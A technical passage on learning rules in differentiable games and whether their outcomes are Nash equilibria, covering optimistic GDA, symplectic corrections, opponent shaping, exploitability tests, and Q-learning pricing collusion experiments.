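Optimistic GDA, which also uses the previous gradient, has all of GDA's attractors and some additional ones. To see why, let λ be an eigenvalue of J, γ the step size and s = γλ. Under GDA, each step multiplies the corresponding component of a small displacement by 1 − s. Under optimistic GDA, the component u follows

u(t + 1) = (1 − 2s)u(t) + s u(t − 1).

Its growth factor μ therefore satisfies μ² = (1 − 2s)μ + s. When s is small, one solution is close to −s, and that part dies out almost immediately. The other is about

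1 − s + s².

If λ has positive real part, this factor has absolute value below 1 for small steps, just as 1 − s does, so GDA's attractors are also attractors of optimistic GDA. Daskalakis and Panageas prove this for every step size below 1/(2L), where L bounds how fast the gradient of f can change.

The two rules differ when the players circle. If λ = iβ, GDA multiplies the squared distance to the critical point by 1 + γ²β² at each step, so the players spiral outwards, while optimistic GDA multiplies it by about 1 − γ²β², so they spiral inwards. This helps in the game f = xy, because it brings the players to the Nash equilibrium. But the eigenvalues are also purely imaginary in f = x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy, so optimistic GDA converges to the origin there too, even though player 2 is then at a minimum of the function it is trying to maximize. This explains why optimistic GDA reached non-Nash points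 from more starts than GDA in the earlier experiment.

Purely imaginary eigenvalues are rare, since almost any small change to the costs gives them a nonzero real part. But at a fixed step size, optimistic GDA can also converge to points whose eigenvalues have a slightly negative real part, down to about −γβ²/2. In the second game β² is 15, so with γ = 0.01 a similar point would still attract if the real part were −0.07. This margin shrinks to zero with the step size, leaving only the purely imaginary case.

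### Corrections that damp rotation

Consensus optimisation and the symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA) use second derivatives to stop players from circling. Consensus optimisation replaces the direction ω with

ω + κJᵀω,

where κ is a positive constant. The added term is κ times the gradient of ½|ω|², so it draws the players towards places where all slopes are small. SGA, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, uses ω + κAᵀω instead, where A is the antisymmetric part of J.

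Neither correction distinguishes between Nash and non-Nash points. Near a critical point, consensus optimisation replaces J with J + κJᵀJ, and SGA replaces it with J + κAᵀJ. For the familiar game, this gives:

| Rule | Trace | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| GDA | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Consensus optimisation | 0.75 + 1.78κ | 0.11(1 + 0.75κ + 0.11κ²) |
| SGA | 0.75 + 0.72κ | 0.11(1 + 0.36κ²) |

All of these are positive, so the origin attracts under all three rules, whatever the value of κ. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry prove the same for f = x²/2 + xy + y²/20, where player 2 is trying to maximize f but the origin minimizes f in y. Their printed matrix for SGA contains errors, but the correct one has trace 0.9 + 2κ and determinant 0.9(1 + κ²), so their conclusion holds. They also show that GDA converges to the origin in this game when player 2 learns much more slowly than player 1.

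The corrections can even create non-Nash attractors. The origin of f = −x²/2 − y²/8 + 0.6xy repels under GDA at equal rates but attracts under consensus optimisation with κ = 1 and under SGA with κ = 2. Both corrections add an inward pull that comes largely from the interaction between the players, and this pull can outweigh player 1's incentive to move away.

### Local symplectic surgery

Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry designed a rule for two-player zero-sum games whose only attracting critical points are differential Nash equilibria. They call it local symplectic surgery, because it removes the antisymmetric ("symplectic") part of J near critical points. In its simplest form, the flow is

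ż = −½(ω + JᵀJ⁻¹ω),

where z is the joint strategy.

Close to a critical point, ω is approximately Jδ, where δ is the displacement. J⁻¹ω is therefore approximately δ itself, which is the estimate Newton's method uses to find where a function is zero. The second term is then Jᵀδ, and the flow becomes

δ̇ = −½(J + Jᵀ)δ = −Sδ.

The antisymmetric part cancels, so in a zero-sum game S contains only the players' own curvatures, and the point attracts exactly when it is a differential Nash equilibrium. Since S is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real, and the players approach the point without circling it.

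J may not be invertible away from the critical points, so the full version replaces J⁻¹ with

(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ,

where λ is a bounded function of z that is zero at critical points and positive everywhere else. The proof assumes that f has three continuous derivatives, that f and ω do not change arbitrarily fast, and that J has no eigenvalue with zero real part at any critical point. It also assumes that the added term never exactly cancels ω, which would create a new rest point. Adding a small term that varies over time removes the need for this last assumption.

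Inverting a matrix at every step would take far too much computation for a neural network. The practical algorithm instead keeps an extra vector v and updates it by gradient descent on |Jv − ω|² + λ|v|², so that v approaches the solution of the required equations. At the same time, the players move along ω + Jᵀv, with steps that become much smaller than those of v. The algorithm needs only products of J or Jᵀ with vectors, so each step takes the same order of computation as a step of consensus optimisation.

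The two-variable test game is

f = e^(−0.01(x² + y²)) × [(0.3x² + y)² + (0.5y² + x)²].

In the game mentioned earlier, GDA has three Nash attractors and one non-Nash attractor. From a starting point where GDA reached the non-Nash attractor, the corrected flow moved away and ended at a local Nash equilibrium. The practical algorithm at first followed GDA and began to circle the non-Nash point because v had not yet settled, then left once v had settled. Non-Nash points can still slow the algorithm down, even though they no longer attract it.

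The correction does not help with Nash saddles in games that are not zero-sum. In the earlier game with costs x₁²/2 + 2x₁x₂ and x₂²/2 + 2x₁x₂, J is already symmetric, so the correction has no antisymmetric part to remove and the players still leave the equilibrium.

### A second-order method with a known rate

Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games*, identify only two earlier methods whose attractors are all local Nash equilibria, and neither came with a convergence rate. One is local symplectic surgery. Their own method begins with the flow

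ż = −[JᵀJ(J + Jᵀ) + E]⁻¹Jᵀω,

where the matrix E keeps the expression in brackets invertible and vanishes at critical points. Near a critical point, Jᵀω is approximately JᵀJδ, and the flow reduces to

δ̇ = −(2S)⁻¹δ.

Inverting a symmetric matrix does not change the signs of its eigenvalues, so the attractors are again exactly the differential Nash equilibria. However, players now move fastest in the directions where their costs curve least.

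The discrete version adds a term that prevents overshooting in these flat directions. Gupta and colleagues prove that, near a local Nash equilibrium, a suitable step size shrinks the distance to it by at least a constant factor per step. A faster variant takes steps similar to the Gauss–Newton method, which minimises a sum of squares (here ½|ω|²), until the steps become short. It then switches to the discrete rule, which can leave the area if the nearby critical point is not a Nash equilibrium. Another version handles convex constraints, including ones that link the two players' choices.

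Gupta and colleagues write that under their assumptions every solution of the flow converges to a strict local Nash equilibrium. The familiar game is a counterexample, because it meets all the assumptions but has no Nash equilibrium, and x grows like e^(2t) under the flow. The theorem for the discrete method assumes that an equilibrium exists and concludes only that the method reaches one if it converges.

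### Costs, cycles and the need to agree on a rule

The guarantees for both methods apply only near critical points. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry acknowledge that their algorithm could settle into a cycle elsewhere. They also warn that divergence doesn't prove that a game has no equilibrium, since the players may have started too far from one.

These methods are also limited by how much computation they need. Local symplectic surgery needs several products with J at each step, whereas GDA needs only gradients. Gupta and colleagues' method solves a system of equations involving all the players' variables. With a million weights in total, the matrix for that system would have a trillion entries.

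The rules also assume that both players adopt them, and the familiar game shows how much this matters. Under the simple form of local symplectic surgery, the players follow

ẋ = 0.25x and ẏ = −y.

Player 2's strategy returns to zero as x grows, although its own gradient would move it towards 0.6x. As a result, f, which player 2 is meant to increase, falls without limit.

If player 2 refuses and uses ordinary gradient steps, y approaches 0.48x and f is about 0.048x². Since x keeps growing, player 1's cost rises without limit, whereas it would have gone to zero if both players had used gradient steps. If player 2 alone adopts the corrected rule, f again falls without limit in almost every run. Player 2 therefore does better with gradient steps whatever player 1 does. An engineer who trains both networks of a GAN can impose a common rule, but separate agents with opposed interests may not agree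 to one.

### Anticipating the other player's learning

Opponent-shaping rules account for the other player's learning. Under Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each player predicts the other's next gradient step and lowers its own cost as it would be after that step, taking into account how its own choice affects the step. Unlike all the rules above, LOLA can move the rest points themselves.

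The earlier market with two firms illustrates this. Firm i produces xᵢ and earns xᵢ(1 − x₁ − x₂). If firm 1 expects firm 2 to take a gradient step of size η, it predicts that firm 2 will produce

x₂ + η(1 − x₁ − 2x₂).

Producing more now makes firm 2 produce less after its step, so firm 1 has an extra reason to expand. With η = 0.25, learning converges for each combination of rules, and the firms' profits are:

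| | Firm 2 uses gradient steps | Firm 2 uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses gradient steps | 0.111 and 0.111 | 0.090 and 0.120 |
| Firm 1 uses LOLA | 0.120 and 0.090 | 0.094 and 0.094 |

Each firm earns more with LOLA whatever the other does, but both earn less when both use it than when neither does. When both use it, they produce 0.375 each instead of the Nash output of 1/3. Either firm could then earn more by cutting its output to about 0.31 if the other kept producing 0.375. The outcome is not a critical point of the original game, since the slope of each firm's profit with respect to its own output is not zero there.

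Shaping can also help both players. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) reports that LOLA leads to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but can also produce "arrogant" behaviour that prevents convergence, as each player assumes that the other will give way. The paper also analyses LookAhead, a simpler rule in which a player anticipates the other's step but ignores its own influence on it. The predicted step is zero at a critical point, so LookAhead leaves the game's critical points in place. The paper's new method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), lies between LookAhead and LOLA.

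Letcher and colleagues prove that, in every differentiable game, players who use LookAhead reach an equilibrium if they start close enough to it, and almost never settle at a strict saddle. SOS has the same guarantees. Equilibrium here means a stable fixed point, as *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) notes for SOS. The theorem does not exclude convergence to other points. In a two-player zero-sum game, LookAhead's correction is the same as SGA's near a critical point, with η in place of κ. LookAhead therefore also converges to the non-Nash origin of the familiar game.

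### Whether any rule can succeed everywhere

The familiar game has no Nash equilibrium, so no rule can converge to one. Finite games, where each player has finitely many actions and chooses the probability of each, always have at least one Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, so we can ask whether a given rule converges to it.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled learning rule is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. A rule is uncoupled if no player's adjustment depends on the other players' payoffs, as in gradient play. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic, continuous-time rules that respond only to the players' current strategies.

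A ring of three players shows why. Each player has two actions and wants to differ from the next player, so the only equilibrium is mixed. Player 1 is indifferent between its actions when player 2 chooses its first action with some probability p, which depends on player 1's payoffs. The equilibrium probabilities for players 1 and 3 could be anything, depending on the payoffs of players 2 and 3, which player 1's rule does not use. For the rule to stay at the equilibrium in every such game, it must leave player 1's strategy unchanged whenever player 2 uses probability p.

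Close to the equilibrium, player 1's movement therefore depends only on player 2's deviation, and the same argument applies to the others around the ring:

δ̇₁ = c₁δ₂, δ̇₂ = c₂δ₃ and δ̇₃ = c₃δ₁.

The eigenvalues of this system are the three cube roots of c₁c₂c₃. If the product is nonzero, they are evenly spaced on a circle around zero, so at least one has a positive real part. Some deviations therefore grow, no matter which smooth rule the players use.

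The argument does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, where each player's payoffs determine the other's, so a rule like local symplectic surgery can use both players' costs and still count as uncoupled within that class. Rules with memory can also get around the argument. Those of Toonsi and Shamma, for instance, can stabilise mixed equilibria, though only when play starts near them.

Random experimentation also helps. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that in any game with a pure Nash equilibrium, players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach such an equilibrium with probability 1. Under one such rule, a player repeats an action if everyone made the same choices in both periods and the action was a best reply, and otherwise chooses at random. The players stop only when they happen to play an equilibrium twice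 in a row. With 20 players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, the chance of this is about one in a trillion if everyone chooses at random in both periods.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) drops the requirement that rules be uncoupled and considers any continuous rule that takes the players from one joint mixed strategy to the next. It shows that in some finite games, the long-run behaviour of every such rule includes more than Nash equilibria, for example cycles, even if the rule uses unlimited knowledge of the payoffs. The result extends to approximate equilibria, where players may still gain slightly by deviating. It concerns behaviour from all starting points together, so a rule may still reach an equilibrium from many of them.

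Even where a suitable rule exists, it may be too hard to compute. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that if every game had a "locally tractable" rule that converges to Nash equilibria, then P would equal PPAD. P contains the problems that computers can solve efficiently, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite game is among the hardest problems in PPAD. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ. The paper proves only a related theorem with a weaker conclusion, that PPAD would equal CLS, a class contained in PPAD that includes finding points where gradient descent on a single function stops.

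The barrier that Soleymani and colleagues proved for zero-sum games on a box, described earlier, concerns global convergence to the set of first-order Nash equilibria, and it applies even though that set includes non-Nash critical points. It does not contradict the guarantee for local symplectic surgery, which makes non-Nash critical points repel, because that guarantee covers only starting points near a Nash equilibrium.

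## What a learned outcome shows about the agents' incentives

Some games have no Nash equilibrium, and learning rules often fail to reach the ones that exist. The outcome of training is therefore only indirect evidence of what each agent would gain or lose by acting differently. Three conclusions that people draw from it each depend on a premise that fails in some games: that no agent can gain by deviating once training has converged, that a strategy is not an equilibrium if training never reaches it, and that the outcome reflects the game and not the training method.

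### "Training converged, so no agent can gain by deviating"

For a single learner, the learned outcome is a nearly reliable guide to its incentives, because gradient descent normally ends at a local minimum of the learner's loss. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that this reasoning does not apply to several learners because there is no single quantity that they all optimise.

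When agents converge in joint training, they return to the same point after a small disturbance, with all of them reacting. Joint training doesn't test whether one agent could gain by changing while the others stayed fixed, so an agent can stop changing even when it has a better option.

The conclusion holds for agents without regret, because each does at least as well in the long run as with its best fixed strategy. If such agents settle on one joint strategy, each agent's strategy is a best reply to the others, so they have reached a Nash equilibrium. If they never settle, Bichler and colleagues point out that having no regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a distribution over joint actions that can include dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

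With suitable step sizes, gradient descent has no regret when each player's cost is convex in that player's own variables, but it can have regret otherwise. For example, in the game f = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, player 1's average cost tends to 0 as the players converge to the origin. If player 1 had stayed at x = 1 against the same sequence of y values, its average cost would have tended to −0.125.

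The difference matters when a safety argument relies on equilibrium. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) trains one language model as both an attacker, which writes prompts, and a defender, which answers them. It proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's response to every prompt is safe, as judged by the reward model that scores the game.

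In short, the argument relies on neither player being able to gain by changing strategy alone. The defender could refuse every request, which Liu and colleagues assume scores zero, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. The attacker could switch to any other prompt, so no prompt can push the defender's score below its equilibrium value. Neither step works at a critical point that isn't a Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and convergence alone would not show that training had reached one.

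### Freezing one player

The freezing test from the GAN experiments, in which one agent keeps learning while the others stay fixed, works in any game. In the familiar game, suppose that player 2 stays at y = 0 and that a small disturbance moves player 1 to x = 0.01. Under the flow, ẋ = x/4, so

x(t) = 0.01e^(t/4),

which reaches 1 after 4 ln 100, or about 18.4, time units. If both players learn from the same start, then

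x(t) = 0.01(2.29e^(−0.2t) − 1.29e^(−0.55t)).

In that case x rises to 0.0113 while player 2 is still catching up, and then dies away.

| Time | x, with y frozen at 0 | Player 1's gain, with y frozen | x, with both learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.00015 | 0.0076 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.0019 | 0.0030 |
| 18.4 | 1.000 | 0.125 | 0.0006 |

The test can easily miss the gain. A researcher who stopped at time 5 would measure a gain of 0.00015 and might mistake the origin for an equilibrium. Without the initial disturbance, player 1 would never move, because its slope at x = 0 is zero. The test must also cover each player in turn, because testing only player 2 would miss player 1's gain. With x frozen, y returns to zero after a disturbance, and player 2 has nothing to gain.

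### Measuring exploitability

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) defines exploitability in two-player zero-sum games as half the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to a best response. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In the familiar game with both numbers between −1 and 1, player 1 could gain 0.125 at the origin and player 2 could gain nothing, so the exploitability there is 0.0625.

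In most large games, computing an exact best response takes too long. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) proposed using search and reinforcement learning to approximate one. Their method learned to exploit an agent trained with AlphaZero, an algorithm known for its strength at chess and Go.

Such an estimate is a lower bound, because a deviator that learns poorly finds only part of the possible gain. To tighten the bound, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) obtains three deviating policies by different methods and uses the one that gains most.

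A large gain is therefore more informative than a small one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an exploiter with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, against frozen policies from several algorithms. The exploiter learned to win more than half its games against each of them, so none had reached a Nash equilibrium. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), exploiters played against a self-play agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. They earned about 0.25 units per round against later versions of the agent, less than against early versions. The agent may have become harder to exploit, or the exploiters may have failed to find its remaining weaknesses.

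### Pricing agents that could gain by deviating

In a 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market. Each agent kept a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. The agents learned to charge more than the one-shot Nash price. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut the other for a single period, the rival also cut its price, and then both prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues interpreted the rival's price cut as a punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable.

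Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents. Each agent chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price of each firm, which gives 225 possible situations. After two million steps, prices were on average about 67% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then froze the tables and tested two kinds of deviation:

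- The one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average it gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 afterwards.
- The best possible plan against the frozen partner raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by up to 93.7%. Both agents were already playing a best response in only one pair.

The partner's price depends only on the last two prices, so the deviator faces a decision problem with 225 situations. Dynamic programming can solve this problem, so the second result is exact rather than a lower bound.

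The two results are compatible because the forced undercut lasts one period, after which the agent returns to its old strategy. An agent following the best plan anticipates its partner's reactions and may never return. Calvano and colleagues had also found that about half their pairs were at a Nash equilibrium along the path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso understand the check behind that finding to cover only single-action changes in situations that the agents actually reach. Such a check can miss a plan that moves play into situations where the partner's table is almost untrained.

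The same study also found that the recovery of prices is weak evidence of punishment. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 situations lead to the same final price or cycle of prices, so prices return after any disturbance. A forced price increase also made the rival cut its price in 960 pairs. As in gradient play, a pair's return to its old behaviour does not show that deviation is unprofitable.

Some of the 17.5% reflects unfinished training. In five pairs that trained until their strategies had stabilised, the average gain was 10.4%. A real competitor would also need to know its rival's whole table to find the best plan. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in actual pricing.

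Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studies agents closer to gradient play. They use soft actor-critic, which adjusts neural networks by gradient steps, and choose from a continuous range of prices. Frick trained 100 pairs of agents for 50,000 periods, froze the networks and forced a one-period deviation. The deviation was unprofitable in 36% of the tests, and in the others it typically gained a few hundredths of a percent. Most of these outcomes are therefore not equilibria, but the agents have little incentive to deviate for one period.

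A deviation can fail even when the agents are not playing mutual best responses. Almost all of the Q-learning pairs passed this test, yet nearly every pair had an agent with a profitable longer plan. Frick therefore can't conclude that high prices are mutual best responses in the 36% of cases where the deviation fails.

Policy-gradient training in larger groups can also end away from equilibrium. Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, trained populations of up to 1,000 agents to guess a hidden fact, rewarding them for being right and for agreeing with their neighbours. They then retrained three randomly chosen agents from scratch, one at a time, with the rest of the population frozen. These three agents' average reward rose by up to 20%, with the largest gains in populations rewarded mainly for accuracy.

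Seier and colleagues conclude that the agents had reached stable policies but not a Nash equilibrium. Some of the retrained agent's gain may come from the design of the test, because that agent had its own weights, whereas all agents shared one network during training.

### "Training never reaches this strategy, so it is not an equilibrium"

This conclusion assumes that learning can converge to every equilibrium. Nash saddles are counterexamples, since gradient play moves away from them even though no player gains by deviating alone. The freezing test still correctly identifies them as equilibria. In the game with costs x₁²/2 + 2x₁x₂ and x₂²/2 + 2x₁x₂, joint learning moves away from the origin. But if player 2 is frozen at zero, ẋ₁ = −x₁, so player 1 returns to zero after any disturbance.

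Learning can also miss an equilibrium because the agents stop exploring. In the pricing game, suppose each firm charges the monopoly price until the other undercuts it, then charges the one-shot Nash price forever. With the experiment's demand model, each firm earns about 0.337 per period at the monopoly price and 0.223 at the Nash price. A firm that undercuts optimally earns 0.412 for one period, a gain of about 0.075. The first period of punishment alone then reduces its profit by 0.114, or 0.108 after discounting by the experiment's factor of 0.95. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable, and these strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

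Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built such a punishing strategy by hand and confirmed that it fits into the same table the learning agents use, but they found no sign of it in the trained pairs. When they matched trained agents with a punisher that started out cooperative, 77% undercut it within four periods, which triggered permanent low prices. They explain that exploration fades during training and that most of the table outside the usual path of play remains almost untrained. The absence of punishing strategies therefore reflects what the agents tried and does not show that such strategies would fail.

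One can test whether a strategy is an equilibrium by assigning it to the agents and checking whether any of them could gain by deviating. This test doesn't show whether training would have led them to that strategy.

### "The outcome reflects the game and not the training method"

Reasonable learning methods can lead to different outcomes even when the agents' costs are the same, so a learned outcome doesn't reflect incentives alone. For example, changing the ratio of learning rates can make a non-Nash attractor unstable.

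The pricing experiments show that the learning method can have a large effect on the outcome. In Frick's market, soft actor-critic agents captured on average about 30% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Frick reports that PPO agents captured more than 80% in the same market within about 5,000 periods, but they did so by charging high prices whatever the rival did. A regulator who saw only the PPO agents' higher prices might suspect that they punished price cuts more strongly, although they did not punish them at all.

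The learned prices also depend on the design of the Q-learning agents. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso let the agents choose from 200 prices instead of 15 over the same range, with the same amount of training, average prices fell from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly price. A finer price grid slightly changes the game, but mainly it gives the agents far more situations to explore in the same number of steps.

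Poor results can also come from the method. Rudolph and colleagues tested seven algorithms on five games with hidden information, in which simple self-play can produce highly exploitable strategies. They completed 7,000 training runs and computed exactly how exploitable the resulting strategies were. After tuning, ordinary policy-gradient methods did best, ahead of algorithms built on game-theoretic procedures with convergence guarantees. Many researchers had believed that policy-gradient methods were unsuited to such games. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that the methods may have been badly tuned in earlier studies, for instance by rewarding randomness too little. They caution that four of the five games are similar to one another and that other settings might favour the other algorithms.

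The outcome also reflects the game, not just the learning method, because the agents' reasons to react to one another come from the game.

### What different tests detect

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each agent's gradient | Whether the agents are near a critical point | Whether an agent is at a minimum or a maximum of its own cost |
| Curvature in each agent's own variables | Small deviations that pay | Large deviations that pay |
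| Repeated runs with other learning rates | Whether the outcome depends on how fast the others react | Non-Nash points that survive the rates tried |
| Training one agent against frozen opponents | A profitable deviation and a minimum for its size | Gains that the deviator fails to find |

As with GANs, neither a negative curvature estimate nor a gain against frozen opponents proves that the agents have converged to a non-Nash attractor, because their training may be unfinished.

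Changing the learning rates is most informative at the extremes, because a player that learns far faster than its opponent leaves any point where its own cost curves downward. In a two-player game without borderline curvature, a point that attracts learning both when player 1 is much faster and when player 2 is much faster must therefore be a local Nash equilibrium. Moderate changes prove little, as in the familiar game, where doubling or halving the rates would reveal nothing because the origin stops attracting only when player 1 learns at least four times as fast as player 2. Failure to converge at some rates doesn't prove that a point is not a Nash equilibrium, because outside two-player zero-sum games a Nash equilibrium can also lose its stability.

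A local Nash equilibrium can be highly exploitable. In the earlier game f = 0.2xy − cos y, gradient play can end at such a point, yet player 2 could more than quadruple f by jumping to a distant y. Neither a curvature test nor retraining player 2 by small gradient steps from its current position can detect this. Retraining player 2 from several new starting positions is more likely to reveal the better move.

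### When a profitable deviation matters in practice

A profitable deviation matters most when the other agents cannot respond. For example, an attacker facing a deployed model with fixed weights can try prompts or other inputs that gradient steps in training would never have reached. Similarly, a company might retrain its own pricing agent while its competitor's stays the same. In these cases, exploitability against frozen opponents measures the actual risk.

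Replacing an agent can be just as disruptive, even if no agent is trying to exploit the others. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso formed 2,000 random pairs of frozen agents from different training runs. Average prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price, and the drop was as large when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. The high prices therefore depended on each agent playing with the partner it had trained with. In the 2020 experiment, where rematched agents continued to learn, their extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% of the monopoly level, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

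If all agents keep adapting together, how long a deviation pays depends on how quickly the others respond. In the familiar game, suppose that player 1 learns continuously, while player 2 stays frozen except every T time units, when it switches to the best reply to the current x. From one update to the next, x is multiplied by

1.44 − 0.44e^(T/4).

At T = 4 the factor is 0.24, so the players converge to the origin. At T = 8 it is −1.81, so x overshoots zero and each swing is larger than the last. The limit for convergence is about T = 6.9. Player 2 can therefore keep player 1 at the origin without learning all the time, as long as it updates often enough.
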